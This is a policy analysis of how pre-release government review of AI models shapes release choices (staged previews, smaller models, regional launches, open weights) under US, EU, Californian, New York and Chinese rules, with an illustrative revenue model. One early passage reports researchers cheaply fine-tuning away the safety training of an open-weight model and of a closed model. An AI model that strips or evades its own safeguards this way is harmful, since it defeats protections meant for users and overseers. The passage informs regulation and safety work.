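# How Pre-Release Review of AI Models Affects Staged Rollouts and Open-Weight Releases

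## What is a pre-release review, and in what ways can an AI model be released?

Governments increasingly ask to examine powerful AI models before the public can use them, but it is unclear how much these reviews change the way developers release models. In June 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, first offered its model GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the US government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

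A pre-release review is any process in which a developer notifies a public body of a model, or that body examines or approves the model, before release. This definition is deliberately broad, so it includes a letter to an agency as well as a licence. A model can be released in several ways, which differ mainly in who holds its weights.

### Weights and access

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They determine the model's behaviour by fixing how it weighs different parts of its input (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who is running it.

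The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. People use the model through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to those servers and receive answers. Because every request goes through these servers, the developer can log or filter requests, limit how many each customer makes, or close a customer's account. It can also fix a fault for all users at once.

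A developer that publishes open weights gives all of this up. Anyone can download the model, run it privately and modify it. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post open models, can delete their own copy, which stops many casual users. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, points out that determined people can still find copies that others have stored or reposted. A little further training ("fine-tuning") also removes the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Other researchers have done the same to a closed model through its fine-tuning interface, but in that case the developer can at least cut off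 access afterwards.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped to write, calls open release one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. This makes a reviewer's mistake harder to correct when the model is open-weight. Officials who misjudge a closed model can ask for new limits the following week, while any limits on an open-weight model have to come before publication.

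But not everyone who can download a model can run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. Renting machines from a cloud company is often easier, but a free chat website still gives far more people access to a model than a very large download does.

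### Forms of review, from weakest to strongest

Notification requires the least of developers, who tell a public body about a model or give it test results and then continue their work. For example, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required developers of certain models to report test results, but no decision depended on the report.

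Voluntary early access, the current American arrangement, goes further because officials can try the model themselves. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), a developer may give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before it goes to "trusted partners", the organisations that receive it ahead of general release. A model is covered if the government has designated it because of its advanced cyber capabilities. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

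The next kind of review is required testing, in which the developer must run certain tests before release but nobody can block the release because of the results. The EU's AI Act comes close to this for high-risk uses of AI, which need an assessment against standards before deployment.

Approval, or licensing, also gives the regulator the power to refuse a release. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before a later step, such as release, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. They argue that the power to require tests and the power to refuse support each other. A regulator can dictate how a firm runs its tests because the firm cannot sell without approval,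 and firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator usually sets a higher standard than they would. Most of the cost to the firm comes from the tests, and much less from the decision.

Withdrawal happens after release, so it is not strictly a form of pre-release review, but it belongs on the list because developers have to consider it when planning a launch. The FDA can take an approved drug off the market. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Such an order can work because Anthropic holds the weights. If thousands of people had already downloaded a model, a government could do little more than remove it from the official download page.

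This ranking is based on legal force, and practice can differ from it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did the June preview at the government's request. The arrangement was stricter than "request" suggests, because the government had to clear customers first, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on the indicator that covers control over deployment.

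### What brings a model under review

A trigger is the feature that brings a model under review. Many triggers are thresholds, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines as simple decision rules that compare a quantity with a set value and apply more scrutiny to whoever is above it.

For AI, the usual quantity has been training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the EU's AI Act set its at 10<sup>25</sup>. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, instead set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. These quantities are popular because they are concrete and a developer can count them, often before training begins. But they are only indirect measures of danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on particular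 kinds of data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests.

A capability trigger targets dangerous abilities directly, but whether a model meets it can be uncertain because somebody has to measure what the model can do. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmarking process, so a developer cannot look up the threshold in a public document. Developers also use capability triggers in their company safety frameworks, the published rules on which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. Two triggers can lead to different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI placed the strongest version of GPT-5.6 below the "Critical" cyber level of its own framework, while a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

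Other triggers are based on the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Revenue is one way to identify large developers, and other areas of law already use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of American businesses that are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties because they take in less than $500,000 a year. A large developer can't avoid this type of trigger by training a smaller model, but a small firm with a very capable model might not be covered.

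Whether a model needs review can also depend on where and how it is released. A law applies only within its government's jurisdiction, so the same model may need review in one market but not another. The reviewer also has to decide what counts as a release. Drug review in the United States is tied to the marketing of a drug, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, asks whether a company that builds AI only for its own use would be part of the "AI market". The research agenda in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes secure ways for outside authorities to learn of internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds.

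The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes debate both about giving open-weight models stricter requirements, such as more testing, and about exempting them from duties such as reporting. Tse and colleagues favor stricter treatment for the most capable models. They would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one, because users can fine-tune it and nobody can monitor what they do with it.

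What triggers a review matters because a developer can often change the triggering feature, for example by training with less compute, launching in another country first, or keeping the model in-house.

### The ways to release a model

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) is the source of the usual way to order release methods. Solaiman examined how developers released generative AI systems between 2018 and 2022 and sorted the methods into six levels, from most closed to most open: fully closed, where outsiders may not even know the system exists; gradual or staged release; hosted access through an application; access through an API; downloadable weights; and fully open, where everything is available, including the training data and code. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and harder for their developers to control. Solaiman also found that large companies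 had drifted towards the closed end since 2019, while language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to stay near the open end.

The options below follow that order, with regional launches and smaller models added. Solaiman's gradient has no separate place for these two because it measures how much access people get, not where they live or which model they are offered. Both matter when a rule depends on region or model size.

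| Release option | What the developer earns | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment (using a model the company has not released) | No sales, only what the model adds to the company's own work | Everything, including whether outsiders hear of the model |
| Limited preview | Fees from a few selected customers, and early news of faults | Who gets in, and whether they stay |
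| Paid access | Fees from anyone who signs up | The weights, the filters, the usage limits and each account |
| Regional launch | The same fees, from part of the world | As for paid access, though users can share accounts across borders |
| Smaller model | Usually a lower price per use, at a lower running cost | As for paid access, if the model is closed |
| Open weights | Usually nothing for the weights; possible income from hosting and services, and a reputation | Licence terms, which are hard to enforce |

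OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three versions and charged $30 per million output tokens (fragments of words) for Sol, the largest, and $6 for Luna, the cheapest. Developers of open-weight models can also sell hosted access. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens for its V3 model, while OpenAI's older GPT-4 cost $30, according to Solaiman and colleagues. But other companies can host V3 too, which leaves DeepSeek little room to raise its price. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) say it is uncertain whether any of the business models emerging around open weights will last.

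Developers also combine the options. A staged rollout widens access in steps, normally starting with a limited preview. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a broader group and through an API, and made it downloadable only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until the weights are public, a developer can stop the rollout or return to narrower access at any step. A developer can also lose control of the schedule. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days after its developer began offering hosted access only.

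### What would have happened without the review?

The effect of a pre-release review is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done if the government had made no request. A limited preview that follows a request is therefore not necessarily a result of it, because the developer might have limited the preview anyway.

GPT-5.6 shows how government review and a company's own staged rollout can overlap. OpenAI attributed the limited preview to the government's request, but the same announcement also gave a safety reason for a "phased release": benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model. Axios reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the number to about 20. On that account, the review narrowed a first stage that OpenAI was already considering.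 The government may also have influenced that earlier plan, since OpenAI had by then been showing the model to officials for a month. Some limits are unrelated to safety or government. OpenAI also planned to offer a very fast version of Sol, running on Cerebras chips, only to select customers until it had more capacity.

Other effects involve no public announcement or visible launch delay, such as when a developer trains a smaller model to stay under a threshold or never offers a model outside the company.

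A review can also change which models customers use without changing how any developer releases its models. Suppose a closed model waits a month for clearance, and some customers adopt a rival's open-weight model in the meantime. Open-weight models then have a larger share of use. Showing that customers have moved between developers requires different evidence from showing that a developer has changed how it releases models.

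China's open-weight developers offer an example of each from before the American reviews of 2026. Baidu, a technology company whose chief executive had long praised closed models, changed its choice and released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues connect the change with competitive pressure from successful open models. Over the year to August 2025, Chinese developers of open models also drew slightly ahead of American ones in their share of Hugging Face downloads, with 17.1% against 15.8%. Meinhardt and colleagues write that users liked DeepSeek's models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. Any growth in open-weight use after June 2026 therefore has to be measured against a trend that was already under way.

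## Which rules call for review before release, and what triggers them?

None of the main American or European rules requires a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose AI model. The US government invites developers to submit certain closed models, the EU requires a notification and safety testing, and California requires developers to publish information about their releases. China's rules come closest to requiring approval, but they apply to services offered to the public rather than to models.

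### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text of Section 3, which told several departments to produce two things within 60 days, including a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as covered.

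The other was the voluntary framework for early access, which has a window of up to 30 days. Developers can also use it to ask whether a model still in development would be covered, and to work with officials to choose the "other trusted partners" that receive the model next.

The order's only trigger is cyber capability. It contains no test of energy use, training compute or company size, although JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* described covered models as the most powerful, "high-energy" ones. A fairly small model could qualify if it were good enough at hacking.

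The 30-day window ends when partners receive the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer for members of Congress, also describes it this way. Press reports often shortened the arrangement to a 30-day review before release, which sounds like a review before public release. A developer that gave officials a model on 1 September and used the full window would offer it to partners around 1 October. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might get the model a day later or several months later.

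The order therefore describes a staged rollout in which the government gets access first, then partners, then the public. Its stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Early access gives these organisations time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. A developer that takes part in the framework may start with a limited preview because the order describes one, so a limited preview does not necessarily mean that officials found something alarming in the model.

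The order doesn't define "other trusted partners", as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out, and Axios reported in August that nobody outside the government knew whether foreign governments would qualify. In September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, 2026), which suggests that the administration expects even a close ally's government testers to wait for US review.

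A draft from May had a 90-day review period, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, which describes the cut to 30 days as part of the most substantial change in the final text. While officials were still working on the draft, Axios reported that the process had exposed how conflicted the administration was about the issue.

### Is the American review really voluntary?

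The clause at the end of section 3 disclaims mandatory licensing and any "preclearance, or permitting requirement". The rest of the section is consistent with this, since it sets no standard that a model must pass and does not empower officials to refuse a release if they find a problem.

Just Security, an American law and policy journal, published an argument that the president had to make the scheme voluntary. According to the argument, a mandatory scheme would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress, and courts would have quickly blocked it without one.

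But the clause limits only what section 3 authorises. Under section 5, the agencies keep all their other legal powers, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls, which rest on separate legal authority, against Anthropic's models ten days after the president signed the order.

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the progressive Center for American Progress, relies heavily on that action in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives have made a similar but milder point, that bypassing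 the review is risky, particularly if safety concerns emerge after a release.

These positions are compatible. The order imposes no legal duty to submit a model, but a developer may still have good reason to fear the consequences of not submitting one. The strength of that fear can be learned only from how officials and companies behave, not from the text of the order.

### The unpublished August framework

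Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and went through it with AI companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. The threshold for covered models is classified, but the order does not classify the framework itself. A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the administration did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. What the public knows about it therefore comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards.

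According to these people, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios reported that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Ramkumar's sources described a narrower test, based on state-of-the-art benchmark performance in cybersecurity and hacking. If the broader account is right, the framework may cover more than the cyber capabilities that the order mentions.

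In practice, the framework seems to apply to very few companies. Ramkumar names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the most likely to be affected, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit models.

The sources also said that companies would store the model in a high-security environment during a review, limit employees' access to it and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release. This differs in emphasis from the order, which lets developers ask about models still under development. Officials who examine a nearly finished model learn more about what the public will get, but the developer has less time to change it before launch.

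### Open weights in the American framework

The order does not mention open weights. The exemption comes from the August framework, which defines covered models as closed and adds that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them.

This leaves some cases unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could voluntarily submit a model, or what submission would mean for them. Some worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. The reported wording also does not specify what happens to a model that a developer first sells through an API and later publishes, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

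The exemption probably makes little difference for Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, two advanced open models. The framework relies on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. Removing the exemption would matter mainly for American developers of open models, such as Nvidia.

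Officials began to reconsider almost at once, telling companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework (Daily Signal, 2026). By 13 August the White House was reportedly preparing to do so (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, 2026). No published text shows whether it went ahead. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the range of models covered as an unanswered question. The latest version that people with knowledge of the document have described covers only closed models, and it may be out of date.

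### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Its heaviest duties are for models with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

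A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their training compute in advance, so this duty can arise well before a model is ready for release. The developer also has to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It has to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

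The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can sign to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to assessing the risks of each model with systemic risk before placing it on the market, and to writing a "Model Report" that documents those risks and explains why they consider them acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should receive the report by launch. A signatory acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version on time.

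There is no waiting period after the AI Office receives the report. A developer can launch the same day, so any delay comes from testing the model and writing the report.

The Code also calls for a standing safety framework that applies across a company's models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an American organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates what such a framework contains. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company's practices fit both the EU Code and California's law. It includes harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks it assesses, so it is considerably broader than the cyber test in the American order.

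Open-weight developers get a partial exemption. If they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, they do not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for authorities and companies building on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret "open-source" strictly, so a licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify.

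The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The developer of an open-weight model above the threshold has the same safety duties as the developer of a closed one, unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no such risk.

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

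### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its computing threshold is higher than the EU's, at more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the total includes the developer's later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must also publish and follow a company safety framework. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will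 contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The law requires developers to publish a report, but no official reads it before launch, and the state cannot use it to refuse a release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish what the law requires or breaks its own framework. A developer could in principle report a worrying test result accurately and release the model the same day, though its own framework might forbid that.

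SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Publishing weights counts as deployment, so it requires the same report as opening an API. The law also covers some models that a company never releases, because large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have applied this standard themselves, without an official clearing each model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amended act drops the prohibition and requires disclosure. It also gives developers 72 hours to report safety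 incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Other states may follow, and Congress may replace all these laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) mentions Illinois's SB 315 alongside the two acts and describes an OpenAI proposal to write the state rules into federal law and bar states from making their own.

### China

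China reviews generative AI mainly through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images or other content. A service needs review if it has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people, which regulators interpret broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The amount of compute used to train a model does not affect whether review is required.

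The provider of such a service must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before opening a chatbot to the public, so the process works much like approval. The Measures set no deadline for the regulator to finish. A company that builds its service on another company's already filed model usually goes through a simpler registration with local authorities.

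Unlike the American assessment, this one concentrates on what a service produces for users, including politically forbidden content, discrimination and violations of privacy. A model with strong hacking abilities could pass if its answers to the test questions were acceptable.

The Measures do not cover research, internal use or services that are unavailable to the public in mainland China. They contain no specific exemption for open weights, but because they regulate services, publishing weights appears to fall outside them too. A Chinese developer can therefore need official acceptance for its own public chatbot but not for releasing the weights it runs on.

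### How the rules apply to the same model

Suppose a large American company trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, finds that it is excellent at hacking and wants to publish the weights worldwide. Under the August framework as reported, US officials would not expect to examine the model before release. The EU would require notification and safety testing, and California would require a public report. If the company kept the weights closed, its European and Californian duties would stay largely the same, but the US government would expect to see the model before anyone else outside the company.

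| Regime | Who and what triggers it | Before release | Time | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Executive Order 14409 and August framework) | Developers of closed models with state-of-the-art cyber capability; exact threshold classified | Voluntary government access, then trusted partners | Up to 30 days before partners; partner stage has no set length | Excluded in August; officials considered adding them |
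| European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; systemic risk presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Notification, testing and, for signatories, a Model Report | Notification within two weeks; report by launch, with a possible short extension | Partly exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk |
| California (SB 53) | Developers using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Public transparency report | No waiting period | No exemption |
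| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Public disclosure | No waiting period | No general exemption |
| China (Interim Measures) | Providers of generative AI services to the mainland public that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | No fixed limit | No specific exemption; publishing weights alone appears to fall outside |

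## Why would a review change the way a model is released?

A pre-release review requires a developer to pay for tests and paperwork and to wait while officials do their work. Officials may also refuse the release or attach conditions. If another way of releasing the model avoids enough of this expense, delay and risk, a developer that wants to make money will choose it. How much is enough depends largely on how quickly a new model loses its value.

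### A new model earns most in its first months

On 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI began its limited preview of GPT-5.6, the American AI policy writer Dean Ball argued that every week of delay uses up part of the short period in which developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost. He wrote that these models cost an enormous amount to train, and that competitors catch up and margins shrink within a few months of broad release. He added that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and not only to "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

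When he wrote, Ball, who had advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on AI, had accepted a job at OpenAI, the company whose model the government was holding back, but had not yet started. Eight days earlier, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new team there called Strategic Futures. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (Graves and Bodach, 2026) gives his start date as 6 July and says he would remain a fellow at their think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). His argument may still be right, but it is worth checking against other people's figures.

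*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates OpenAI's finances while GPT-5 was its leading model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. Epoch AI, a research group with commercial ties to OpenAI and other developers, published the estimate. In those four months, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to serve users. The gross profit of around $2 billion was less than the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the GPT-5 base model within three months of the launch.

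These figures support Ball's claim that the window is short, but they don't show revenue falling to zero. The $6 billion came from all of OpenAI's products, and the company's monthly revenue rose from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion at the end of the year. A company that has to delay a launch also keeps selling its previous model, so it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in, which shrinks as rivals catch up.

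### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real model. Suppose a new model brings in 100 units of extra revenue over six months. Revenue is highest on the first day and falls in a straight line to zero, which it reaches when a rival releases something better. A review delays the launch by *d* months, but the rival's date does not move. The developer then loses this share of its revenue:

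1 − (1 − *d*/6)<sup>2</sup>

The formula contains a square because the graph of revenue over time is a triangle. A delay cuts off the tall end and leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape, whose length and height are both (1 − *d*/6) of the original. A one-month delay takes up a sixth of the window but costs 30.6% of the revenue, including 7.6% in the first week.

Suppose the review also costs 1.4 in testing and staff time. After a one-month delay, the larger model is worth 100 − 30.6 − 1.4 = 68.0. The developer could instead release a smaller model that needs no review and earns 75. The review therefore leads the developer to choose the smaller model, which is now worth 7 more than the larger one instead of 25 less.

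In the example, the smaller model becomes the better choice once the delay exceeds about 23 days. GPT-5.6 was in limited preview for about 13 days, from 26 June until its general release, which the German broadcaster DW reported for Thursday 9 July. A 13-day delay in the example would leave the larger model worth 84.7, well above the smaller one.

The length of the window matters as much as the length of the delay:

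| Months until revenue reaches zero | Share lost to a one-month delay | Larger model's value after review | Delay at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43.8% | 54.9 | 15 days |
| 6 | 30.6% | 68.0 | 23 days |
| 12 | 16.0% | 82.6 | 45 days |

Sevilla and colleagues think models can stay relevant for longer than GPT-5 did. If so, a review of a given length will take up a smaller share of the time a model is relevant.

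The fixed cost hardly matters to this developer, but it would matter to a smaller one. If both models earned a tenth as much (10 and 7.5) and the review still cost 1.4, the choice would change after only 10 days. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) raised the related concern in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the voluntary American process could favour incumbents.

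### The risk of refusal

Now suppose that the review takes only two weeks, but there is a 10% chance that officials will refuse the release and the model will earn nothing. The larger model's expected value is then 75.1, almost the same as the smaller one's. A developer that could sell the smaller model after a refusal could tolerate a much less predictable reviewer, because avoiding the review would become more profitable only if the chance of refusal reached about 41%.

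A government can also act after the release, as the Commerce Department did in June when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models. A Fortune article on the order (2026) suggested that OpenAI might "think twice" before shipping its next model, for fear of losing billions in revenue. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, and users worldwide regained access the next day, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

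Even a short ban can make it harder to raise money. A forecaster at FutureSearch cut the probability that Anthropic would price its stock market listing before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, because Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, not because it would lose customers. Anthropic still published its prospectus in October. The example leaves out such fundraising difficulties, so it may understate how much developers fear a refusal.

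### Predictions for each way of releasing a model

The table applies the same one-month review to each release option.

| Option | Prediction | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Developers sell a limited preview while they wait | 75.7 |
| Smaller model | Developers release one that needs no review, either instead of the larger model or before it | 75 instead; 91.0 before |
| Regional launch | Developers launch first where no review applies | 83.3 if half the revenue comes from there |
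| Internal deployment | Developers keep their largest models for their own use and sell smaller ones | 75, plus the value of internal use |
| Open weights | If open weights are exempt, developers that would earn little from selling access publish them | Income from hosting and services, which has to exceed 75 |

In a staged rollout, a limited preview helps if the developer can charge for it during the delay. If the preview recovers 25% of the lost month's revenue, the larger model is worth 75.7, which is again slightly more than the smaller model. Below about 23%, the smaller model would still be worth more. A few customers could plausibly bring in that much revenue if they were the developer's biggest spenders. But under Executive Order 14409, the government's window comes before partners get the model, so a preview can earn money only during any wait that follows.

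**Smaller models.** The comparison so far assumes that the developer must choose between the two models. If it already has both, it can sell the smaller one during the review and the larger one afterwards. The smaller model earns 22.9 in the first month, which brings the total to 91.0 if its revenue declines on the same schedule and its customers are willing to upgrade. A review should therefore change the order of releases more often than it keeps large models off the market. The choice is harder for a developer that can afford to train only one model and must pick its size in advance. A smaller version also might not avoid the wait. OpenAI held all three versions of GPT-5.6 in the limited preview, including the cheapest, and Fortune reported that OpenAI hoped to release them generally within weeks.

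Launching first in markets without a review helps only if the developer's duty depends on where it sells the model, as it does in the EU. If half of its revenue comes from those markets, the developer earns 50 there on time and 34.7 late in the reviewed market, for a total of 83.3 after the review cost of 1.4. It would skip a reviewed market that supplied less than about 2% of its revenue, because the late sales there would not cover that cost. American developers don't have this option under the American framework, because officials expect to see a covered model before anyone outside the company does, wherever the customers live.

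A company that can use a model to speed up its own research has a reason to train a large one even if it can't sell it soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. Reviews that apply only to releases may therefore lead companies to sell smaller models without much changing the size of the models they train. The incentive to sell smaller models than they train disappears if the review also covers internal use.

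**Open weights.** If open weights are exempt from review, a developer can avoid the delay by publishing them, but it gives up most of what it could charge for access. It can still sell hosting, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that openness can make a model cheaper for other companies to adapt, which encourages them to use it. Publishing is the best choice here only if it brings in more than the 75 that the smaller closed model earns. This is most likely for developers with few customers willing to pay for closed access, so an exemption should appeal more to second-tier developers than to the leaders.

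### Notches and bunching

A notch is a point at which a small change in a model's size or capability causes a jump in regulatory burden. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is one, because the duties for systemic risk normally don't apply to models below it but all apply as soon as a model crosses it.

Suppose the example has a notch at the size where a model earns 75, so that only larger models are reviewed. A larger model that would earn *V* without a review is worth 0.694*V* − 1.4 after one, which is more than 75 only if *V* is above 110. A developer planning a model worth 80 or 105 would do better to shrink it to the size that earns 75, while one planning a model worth 120 would accept the review.

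If many developers face the same rule, models will cluster just below the threshold and few will appear between 75 and 110. Economists call this bunching and have measured it around tax and employment thresholds. A wider gap above the threshold means that firms find the rule more burdensome. With a delay of one week, the gap would run only from 75 to about 83.

Bunching can occur only if developers know where the threshold is and can control which side of it they are on. Training compute meets both conditions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that the EU's compute threshold would need to move with the frontier if it is meant to cover only frontier models. Developers would still bunch, but at the new threshold.

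Bunching should be weaker among leading developers when the threshold is defined by the best existing models. The Center for American Progress quotes a description of the models that concern the US government as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A leading developer could stay below that threshold only by selling a model worse than those its rivals already offer. That model might earn far less than 75, and if it earned less than 68, the developer would accept the review.

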